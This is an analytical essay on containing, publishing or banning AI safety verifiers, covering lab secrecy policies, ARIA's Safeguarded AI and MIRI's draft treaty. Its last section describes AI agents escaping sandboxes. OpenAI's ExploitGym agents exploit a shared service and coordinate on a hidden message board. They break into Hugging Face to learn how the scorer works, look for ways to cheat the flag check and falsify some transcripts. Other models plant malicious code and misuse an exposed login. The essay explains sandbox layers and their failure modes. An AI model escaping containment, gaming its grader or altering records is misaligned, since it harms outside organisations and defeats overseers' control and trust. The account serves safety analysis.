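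Early signs on recruitment were good. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three more research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and forecast six to eight hires by the end of 2019, though the policy was too new to have had much effect. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the decision partly because it would give other researchers data on the consequences. But such a policy hides much of that data, because outsiders can't tell whether the research MIRI withheld was dangerous, useful or neither. MIRI later made policy and communications its main work and has since proposed an international treaty on AI.

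### Conjecture's rules for secrets

Conjecture, a company that worked on alignment, adopted much more detailed rules. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) applies only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities), such as code that trains models faster. The policy also forbids staff to tell outsiders about Conjecture's interest in certain techniques that other researchers have already published, because this would draw attention to them. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

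Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one within certain groups. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the chief executive, who acts as coordinator, has to justify a refusal.

Opening a project up is much harder. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a secret project becomes private. To make a private project public, every member must agree again, and the team needs approval from a strong majority of the trusted outsiders it consults. These rules protect against a team that has talked itself into releasing something, but they also let the most cautious researcher block publication even if everyone else supports it.

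Conjecture asks staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and dismisses anyone, including senior managers, who leaks deliberately. It treats mistakes leniently so that people will report them. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, when another executive decides. The whole company reviews the policy every quarter.

Some of these rules would cause trouble for a verifier project. Conjecture prefers staff to pass on secrets by word of mouth, which leaves less for a thief to copy, but a team that wants to defend its containment in a safety case needs records that an outside auditor can examine. The coordinator also knows every secret, so one person's carelessness could expose them all. The policy lists five examples of hazardous information but gives little other guidance on what counts as hazardous. The document shows that a small company thought such rules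 workable in July 2022, but not whether they prevented any leaks.

### ARIA's plan for a secure laboratory

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came closest to combining all three measures for work on verifiers. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that checks whether another AI system will stay within agreed limits. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan to use AI to help experts write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid and a specification of what counts as safe. Other AI systems would then look for a proof that a controller for the grid meets the specification, or at least estimate the probability that it doesn't.

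The verifier would also have helped train controllers. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, suggested using it to rule out unsafe actions while a controller learned, and training the controller further on the cases in which it broke the rules. He saw a substantial risk in a recipe for AI that provably follows any specification, because the people it affects may have had no say in the specification. In its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA warned of substantial misuse risks if the work succeeded. A single leak could create both this risk of misuse and the separate risk that the verifier is used to make a general model more capable.

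ARIA therefore split the programme. Several groups would develop the mathematical language and software tools in the open, while a single British organisation would do the machine-learning work behind closed doors. An early notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, called for a secure environment that would prevent leaks of model weights and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. ARIA expected the organisation to protect most inventions as trade secrets, since a patent makes an invention public. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June 2025 call for the main grant, described a "secure production facility" where advanced AI would stay inside and only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees would come out. The methods used inside were still meant to work in many fields.

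ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit, with a diverse board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. The board's remit would cover algorithms, code, models and outside access to them. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, though either could set up a separate non-profit. Applicants could spend up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation and only 10 on the research. ARIA set the requirements but asked applicants to propose their own legal structure, security measures and rules for releasing inventions.

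ARIA did not choose a winner, because it stopped the selection close to the application deadline. It had offered £1 million in total for up to five teams to prepare full proposals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the laboratory was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

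The £18 million went to the open side of the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that new director Nora Ammann published in May 2026, confirms the move and makes work on the tools open-source or permissively licensed by default. Teams that apply the tools may still keep sensitive parts private. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break the software.

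The laboratory's cancellation counts against the claim that containment is worthwhile, at least where companies are likely to build the same thing before a secure organisation can start work. ARIA had spent months looking for a suitable host, and by then its director no longer thought the contained work was worth much. The laboratory never opened, so its cancellation doesn't show whether the security would have held.

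The new plan also treats the use that containment is supposed to prevent as a benefit. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies could use the open tools to train their models to reason better formally, and that a proof checker's feedback is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. He regarded this as good for everyone, because more capable models would make the tools more useful. A supporter of containment could accept releasing a proof checker, which checks only formal proofs, and still want to withhold a verifier that can assess research written in ordinary language.

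## The case for openness and the case for prohibition

ARIA dropped its secure laboratory and put the money into open tools. Supporters of openness would have chosen the open tools from the start, because they think secrecy hides mistakes and keeps useful work from people who need it. Supporters of prohibition would worry about both plans, since AI becomes more capable either way.

### Why some researchers prefer openness

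If only a verifier's makers can run it, nobody else can look for its faults. Suppose five colleagues each have a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault. If they search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 41%. With fifty people, it is over 99%. Colleagues also tend to share assumptions, so the five insiders' chance is probably lower than 41%. Publication allows many more people to look, although independent replication is scarce, so fifty people may not do so.

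Secrecy also makes people repeat work that others have finished, as Soares accepted when MIRI stopped publishing. It can concentrate power too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that a leading company could automate its own research and pull far ahead of the public by using much stronger models internally than the ones it released. The company might then gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. IFP doesn't conclude that companies should release everything, but its warning can support the case for openness. If only a few companies own good verifiers, nobody else can train with them or use them to check those companies' claims.

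The remaining arguments are that secrecy slows defenders and that determined rivals will find the idea anyway. Both came up in a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. For *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed two researchers who had taken the opposite course.

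Rowan Zellers and his team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation. They published the code, at first gave the larger model only to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone several months later. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own version, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that hiding how a system works protects it poorly. Aaron Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to show that withholding the model was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that this made it more important for researchers to have them.

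More recently, ARIA's David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann have defended openness for proof tools. Industry support is broader but less specific. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions that Nvidia and other large technology firms urged US policymakers in July not to ban open-source AI models. Nvidia sells chips that run those models. A company could also sign such an appeal while keeping its own verifiers private.

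### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers borrowed much of this reasoning from computer security without checking that it still applied. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own. Publishing a flaw therefore tends to help defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare the fix.

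In other fields, publishing dangerous knowledge can do little to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key for one of its doors. He acknowledged that the only fully effective remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Uranium enrichment is an even clearer case, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

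Shevlane and Dafoe identify what determines how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain if they couldn't have discovered its contents themselves but are able to use them. Attackers of middling ability, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone", therefore gain the most. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if it draws more people into looking for a solution, and if an effective solution exists that is easy to spread.

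If a team released a verifier that can judge research ideas, the main beneficiary would be a developer with plenty of chips but no good way to score open-ended work. The leading AI companies could probably build their own, and a hobbyist couldn't afford to train a large model with it. A paper describing the method would be most useful to experts who had almost thought of it, whereas the finished weights would save the cost of training for people who couldn't have trained the verifier themselves.

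AI misuse is often hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that software updates can't change. Detection tools help, but attackers can use them too. When Grover's developers ran its articles through their own detector and kept only those that passed, these were harder to detect unless the detector had trained on many articles of this kind. An attacker with a copy of a safety verifier could likewise select malicious programs that pass it.

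Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only deliberate misuse in detail and leave out benefits such as scientific progress and the public's ability to hold AI laboratories accountable. Their conclusion supports reviewing risky papers individually much more than it supports keeping a whole field secret.

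Supporters of prohibition reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because every team could use it. They argue that researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is a good reason to agree on shared rules, but a weaker reason for one safety team to hold back alone when companies and universities are already publishing ways to train models on verifiers' judgements.

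The comparison with software suggests a partial compromise. A team can repair a verifier that wrongly accepts some answers, then describe those errors publicly once users have the repaired version. But if someone has already used the verifier to train a more capable model, repairing the verifier won't make that model less capable. Supporters of openness therefore have a stronger case for releasing test results and known faults than for releasing the weights of a powerful general verifier.

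### Why others want prohibition

Opponents of methods that would speed up the development of dangerous AI see containment as a delay. If the chance of a leak stays at the previous section's invented figure of 14.5% a year, a contained verifier has a 54% chance of leaking within five years and a 79% chance within ten. Even with perfect security, the owner could still use the verifier to train a more dangerous model.

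Scher (2026), who works at MIRI, similarly writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that an important advance in AI is often a small piece of knowledge, which makes it hard to secure. Keeping such advances inside companies would slow a secret project at first but give no lasting assurance that it had stopped.

Supporters of prohibition usually want to stop much more than verifier research. In a 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be safe and the public strongly supported going ahead. The statement doesn't specify which research would have to stop, but MIRI has drafted a treaty that does.

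### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from inspectors. Members would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into monitored facilities.

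These limits wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After t years, a run of 10²² operations could therefore do what now takes

10²² × 3ᵗ

operations. This reaches 10²⁴ when t is about 4.2. In a little over four years, then, developers could match a run that the agreement now bans with one small enough to need no approval. A single breakthrough could shorten this time. The same estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with cutting the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2.

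Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four classes of Restricted Research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- ways to train AI across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or to evade the limits on training
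- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

A new international technical body would sort Restricted Research into two categories, Controlled and Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and let the body review it. They would have to stop Banned Research, and they could not fund, teach or publish it, or help anyone else do it.

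The technical body's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would answer researchers' questions and could change the definition of Restricted Research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change it immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Two foreign governments could therefore decide whether a French or Indian researcher's project was legal.

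Each country would need an agency to stay in contact with researchers in nearby fields, punish violations and handle accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and offers of asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. To partly compensate, the draft has both countries run independent intelligence efforts with access to everything the technical body knows.

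*If Anyone Builds It* contains a stricter variant of the draft. Its Article VIII covers any improvement to the methods for creating the most advanced models that would raise their capabilities or make AI development more efficient, without qualifiers such as "significantly". It also covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The enforcement rules in Article IX extend the monitoring of researchers from their jobs to their whereabouts.

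### Whether the draft covers safety verifiers

Article VIII classifies work by its likely effects and makes no exception for safety research, so a team couldn't avoid the restrictions by showing that it had good intentions.

The payroll gateway described earlier would almost certainly be legal, since blocking messages to unapproved addresses does nothing to improve the training of general AI. A verifier that scores research ideas for use as a reward signal would probably fall into the first restricted class if it significantly raised a model's abilities. DeepSeek's proof verifier is harder to classify, because the draft allows work on applications such as scientific discovery only if general abilities don't advance, and a method for learning from judgements of proofs might work in other subjects. The status of a verifier that its makers use only for checking is also unclear, because someone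 else could use it for training.

The draft allows exceptions for "safety evaluations", and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, published in May 2026, mentions specialised training runs for narrow safety purposes. These are exceptions to the limits on computing power in Article IV and don't remove a method from the list of Banned Research. Any training run large enough to need approval would also have to use techniques on an official list, so a team with a new way of training on a verifier's scores would first have to get that method added to the official list.

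The technical body could classify the most hazardous verifier projects as Controlled instead of Banned. A team would then work under outside monitoring, much as under strict containment, but an international body would set the limits and could end the project.

Governments might also need automated verifiers to enforce the agreement. One of the 28 ways Scher suggests to check compliance is to have AI systems read the code of high-risk organisations and flag restricted research. Such a system would be an automated verifier, and the enforcers would have to contain it. A rule-breaker with a copy could keep rewriting a forbidden program until it passed, and a system that recognised important new training methods might also help someone find them.

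### The precedents

Scher and colleagues take their main precedent from nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making such weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. This "born secret" doctrine might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. A court could have settled the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case as moot.

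The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies forbid inventors from disclosing or using an invention described in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. The United States also treated cryptographic methods as military goods under its export rules until 1996. Other precedents relied on voluntary cooperation. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous experiments with DNA. Starting in 1994, the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

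These cases show that governments have restricted research before, but the nuclear comparison is only partly convincing. A weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, whereas some AI research needs only a few chips. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic advances used in two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had made about half of these advances with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. The draft would leave clusters of that size outside its monitored facilities, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on informants and intelligence to find the people using them. Researchers do need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, which gives inspectors a second chance to detect the work.

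### A proposal to slow down later

Many people who worry about automated research don't want to ban it now. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch and later passed 1,300. The signers asked only for the ability to slow down, so people who disagreed about whether to use it could sign the same letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it with comments from signers. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI development, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

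Soares, whose 2018 policy had made MIRI's research private, thought the letter understated the danger. He especially criticized its appeal to security measures and oversight, which he considered useless against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, containment would also fail against such an AI. His objection applies less to containing today's verifiers, which don't improve themselves.

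IFP divides the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow down is a good response. It finds some evidence for the first. A simple model from the evaluation group METR predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. IFP considers the second and third claims plausible but hard to measure.

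It proposes a conditional version of pacing. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into applications of existing AI, safety research or work that helps society withstand attacks. IFP wants any preparatory policy to meet five tests:

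1. It targets only serious and irreversible harms.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It is worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small.
4. It doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It avoids creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

A general verifier might belong in this scheme both among the activities to slow down and among the safety projects that should get more resources. IFP suggests that AI progress may slow because gains in subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. A verifier that could judge messy work reliably would help remove that obstacle, but it would also help people catch mistakes in AI research. The thresholds would have to depend on how a company used the verifier, which someone would have to check.

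### Objections to a ban

The draft sets numerical limits on computing power, but its limits on research depend on words such as "materially" and "significantly". Soares found such judgements very hard even for MIRI's own results, and the draft asks officials to make them about other people's work before the work exists. Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans in advance, though he admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. A standing office that answers questions would help honest researchers avoid accidental violations. But it couldn't make predictions of those effects accurate, and a cautious researcher might drop a useful safety project while waiting for an answer.

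Another objection is that someone will cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want a global agreement with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities that are developing superintelligence.

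Supporters of prohibition also dispute that cheating would benefit a government. If whoever builds superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, the builder would probably die with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat as long as it trusted the others not to. A government that expected to control the technology would still be tempted. Inspections can reassure the first government that others are complying, but the second would also have to fear getting caught.

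Scher doesn't claim that inspectors would catch everyone, and he considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research and a violator needs few human experts. He guesses that a ban would cut effort on advanced AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, the 4.2 years calculated above would become at least 42. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the first researchers to leave wouldn't all be the most productive ones. Scher calls his own figure speculative, but a ban could still gain decades even if it didn't stop every project.

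A ban might also stop research that would make AI safe. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent similar amounts of time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. Two researchers are too few for a reliable comparison, but supporters of containment can reasonably ask why anyone would give up such help. Scher and colleagues reply that automating alignment research is an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. They want a long halt to give people time to do the research carefully, and their draft would still let researchers use existing models.

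That answer is persuasive if today's models are good enough for the necessary experiments. If they aren't, the ban could prevent the progress needed to lift it, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have had years of success.

Scher also warns that governments could misuse the means of enforcement for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues think the present course is worse, since it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. A ban on verifier research alone would need less surveillance than the full agreement, but it would achieve much less, because companies could keep improving AI in other ways.

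### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how large a chance of catastrophe would justify giving up the benefits of more advanced AI. The rest is about questions that evidence could help answer.

| Question | How the answer affects the choice |
|---|---|
| How much would a safety team's verifier add to a model's abilities, compared with verifiers that companies already have? | A small gain favours openness; a large one favours containment or a ban |
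| How soon would someone else build it? | If others are months away, one team gains little by holding back; if they are years away, delay is worth more |
| Do outsiders find and repair faults faster than attackers exploit them? | If so, the case for openness is stronger |
| How long do controlled environments and limits on access hold? | Containment needs them to last until defences are ready |
| Can a team build a verifier that is useful for only one safety property? | If so, containment is easier and a ban is less necessary |
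| Could governments detect secret research that uses few people and few chips? | If not, a ban mostly restrains the people who obey it |
| Can safety research succeed without general verifiers or more capable models? | If so, a ban sacrifices little safety work; if not, it may never be safe to lift |

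## Whether controlled environments hold

Containment works only if the environment holds until defences are ready, and several environments failed in 2026. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May, July and September from environments meant to keep them offline, and in July they broke into another company's systems. These agents had software tools and long, difficult tasks. A verifier that only reads a file and returns a score is much easier to contain, though the model it helps to train may not be.

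### What each layer limits

When an AI agent runs a program, the operating system enforces process privileges, which determine which files the program may open and which of the computer's functions it may use. The operating system may itself run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates its programs from the real machine. Firewalls and gateways form a network perimeter, which lets traffic through only to approved addresses. An air gap removes the outside connection. Monitoring software checks for suspicious behaviour and alerts staff or stops the experiment.

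| Layer | What it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Process privileges | The files and computer functions a program can use | The operating system has a flaw, or someone granted too many permissions |
| Virtual machine | Access to the real computer and to other experiments on it | The software that simulates the computer has a flaw |
| Network perimeter | The addresses a machine can contact | An approved service has its own route to the internet |
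| Air gap | All traffic to outside networks | People carry files across it, or the agent tampers with something inside |
| Monitoring | How long a breach can continue | The monitor misses the breach, or staff misjudge the alert |

Engineers call an enclosure made of such layers a sandbox, whatever its strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a proposed scale from 0 to 4 for grading each layer. A rule that a program can ignore gets a 1. A barrier gets a 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place.

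### What researchers expected in 2017

The advice to combine these layers predates the agents that broke through them. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) were preparing for AI with human-level abilities. They saw containment as a way to test such systems while researchers developed better safety methods, and didn't expect it to work in the long run. Every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years, so they recommended stacking barriers of different kinds, because barriers of the same kind tend to share weaknesses.

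Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines and firewalls. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for example by preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment should hold even against a superintelligent AI, and might let it answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment, since anyone who used it would fall behind.

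They thought an air gap alone was not enough, because an AI with no outside connection could still falsify its test results, disable the monitoring or alter the hardware. They also warned that developers might ignore or switch off an alarm that seemed to go off for no reason. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake nine years later, when they let a test continue after a real warning.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

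In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from a shared internal service. That service could reach the internet, and it had flaws that nobody knew about.

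There had been warnings for two months. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It kept looking for a solution, and tried and failed to get out through the shared service. Within days other agents were leaving each other notes on the service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

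On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, blocked the known flaws and informed its maker. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents began to exploit a different flaw.

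Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They ran code in 41 places in its production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator control of a group of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own tests on 20 July, 12 days after the agents first got out and 23 days after the June alert.

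The outside investigators, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board.

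To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved a successful break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they didn't think producing them this way would be enough. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to get past the check. METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

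OpenAI's report gives the simpler explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's explanation better accounts for why they continued after they could already produce the flags. But METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though it describes them as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from its data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The counts are therefore approximate, and the motive is an interpretation of what the agents wrote while they worked.

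Hard tasks made the problem much worse. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board.

METR and OpenAI disagree somewhat about whether agents altered the records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be right if they are describing different records. A team that wants to use logs in a safety case would still have to establish which logs an agent can change.

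### Other escapes, and agents with permission to go online

The attack led Anthropic to check its own tests. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April 2026. One of these models also planted harmful code in a public software repository and tried to access money without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

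In another escape at OpenAI on 20 September, a research model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* adds that OpenAI's agents reportedly hacked an Australian government website and hijacked a German-language site. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. California has yet to prove this in court.

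Some incidents involve no failure of isolation, because the company had given the agents internet access. OpenAI did this in one training experiment in May, using a service that applied central controls to web traffic. An agent that couldn't find a file took a login that someone had accidentally exposed online and used it to search Hugging Face. The agent was allowed to use the web, but not another person's login. Stronger isolation wouldn't have prevented this unless OpenAI had also given up the web access the experiment was using, though better training or monitoring might have. A total such as California's 80 is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates escapes from misuse of permitted access.

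Coder's chief executive thinks the escapes mostly reflect bad engineering, and that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. His company sells development environments, so he has an interest in this view, but he is partly right. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to a shared service, and the September escape began with a configuration error. However, the July agents also exploited flaws that the service's maker didn't know about. Careful configuration can limit the damage from such flaws but can't remove them.

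The Center for AI Safety is more pessimistic. It expects that robust containment will take years to achieve, and that AI will improve faster than computer security unless developers deliberately slow down. The 2026 record supports its worry about agents that can find new flaws. That record is weaker evidence about systems with few connections, because OpenAI's agents got out through services the company had left within their reach.

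### What a low escape rate would mean

Three breached organisations don't amount to an escape rate for Anthropic's models. Several runs can enter the same organisation, and the rate also depends on how many runs caused no trouble. An invented example shows how little comfort a low rate would give. If a company reviews 100,000 past runs and finds three escapes, the same rate over a million runs would produce

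3 ÷ 100,000 × 1,000,000 = 30 escapes

Three escapes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 6 to 88 escapes per million runs. A review that found no escapes in 100,000 runs would still be compatible with a rate of almost 30 per million. At 30 per million, the chance of at least one escape is about 26% over 10,000 runs and 95% over 100,000.

These chances assume that each run is independent, which was not true at OpenAI. Once one agent had found a way out, it could tell the others. If 700 of between 20,000 and 100,000 agents joined the attack, the rate was between 7,000 and 35,000 in a million, hundreds of times higher than in the example. Those 700 agents relied on a few flaws in one environment, so counting the flaws and measuring how long each stayed open would help a safety team more than averaging over runs.

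Rates from past models may also underestimate the risk from stronger ones. A model that is better at hacking can find a flaw that earlier models missed in thousands of attempts, and developers give stronger models longer and harder tasks. Training can also encourage a model to probe its surroundings. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the model had done this more often as training went on, because it sometimes earned a reward for it.

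Other changes lower the rate. Developers repair the flaws they discover and can add safeguards. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI's agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. But a team measuring how dangerous a model can be often has to remove such safeguards, so it can't count on that improvement.

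The earlier comparison of containment with open release used a 5% annual chance that a verifier would leak through the computers. OpenAI's agents escaped in three months of 2026, so 5% looks far too low when strong agents work on the same machines as the verifier. An agent with administrator control could copy it. At a leak risk of 50%, containment was the best choice in that comparison only within a narrow range of harms. The 5% figure may still be reasonable for a verifier on a separate computer that no agent can reach.

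### How OpenAI rebuilt its environment

OpenAI announced its first set of changes in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and network controls that should hold even if one experiment or supporting service fails. It says the work caused great cost and delay to research. The company moved safety and alignment experiments to the new environments first. In September, a misconfiguration still gave a model limited internet access.

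The next redesign went further by cutting off internet access for OpenAI's most advanced models during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). The models use stored web pages and simulated websites instead. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

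OpenAI also used its own models to attack the barriers. After July it had kept a few connections for jobs such as logging and checking users' identities. According to an OpenAI post quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access. The outline of the post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between isolated tasks. The company says it has since deployed fixes and tightened its network limits.

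It is hard to know how many flaws remain. One way to estimate this is to have two teams search separately and compare their results. If one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two teams have found 25 of an estimated 30 flaws, so about five would remain. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two groups of agents running on the same model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the estimate would be too low. A team could reduce this problem by using human experts or another company's model for the second search.

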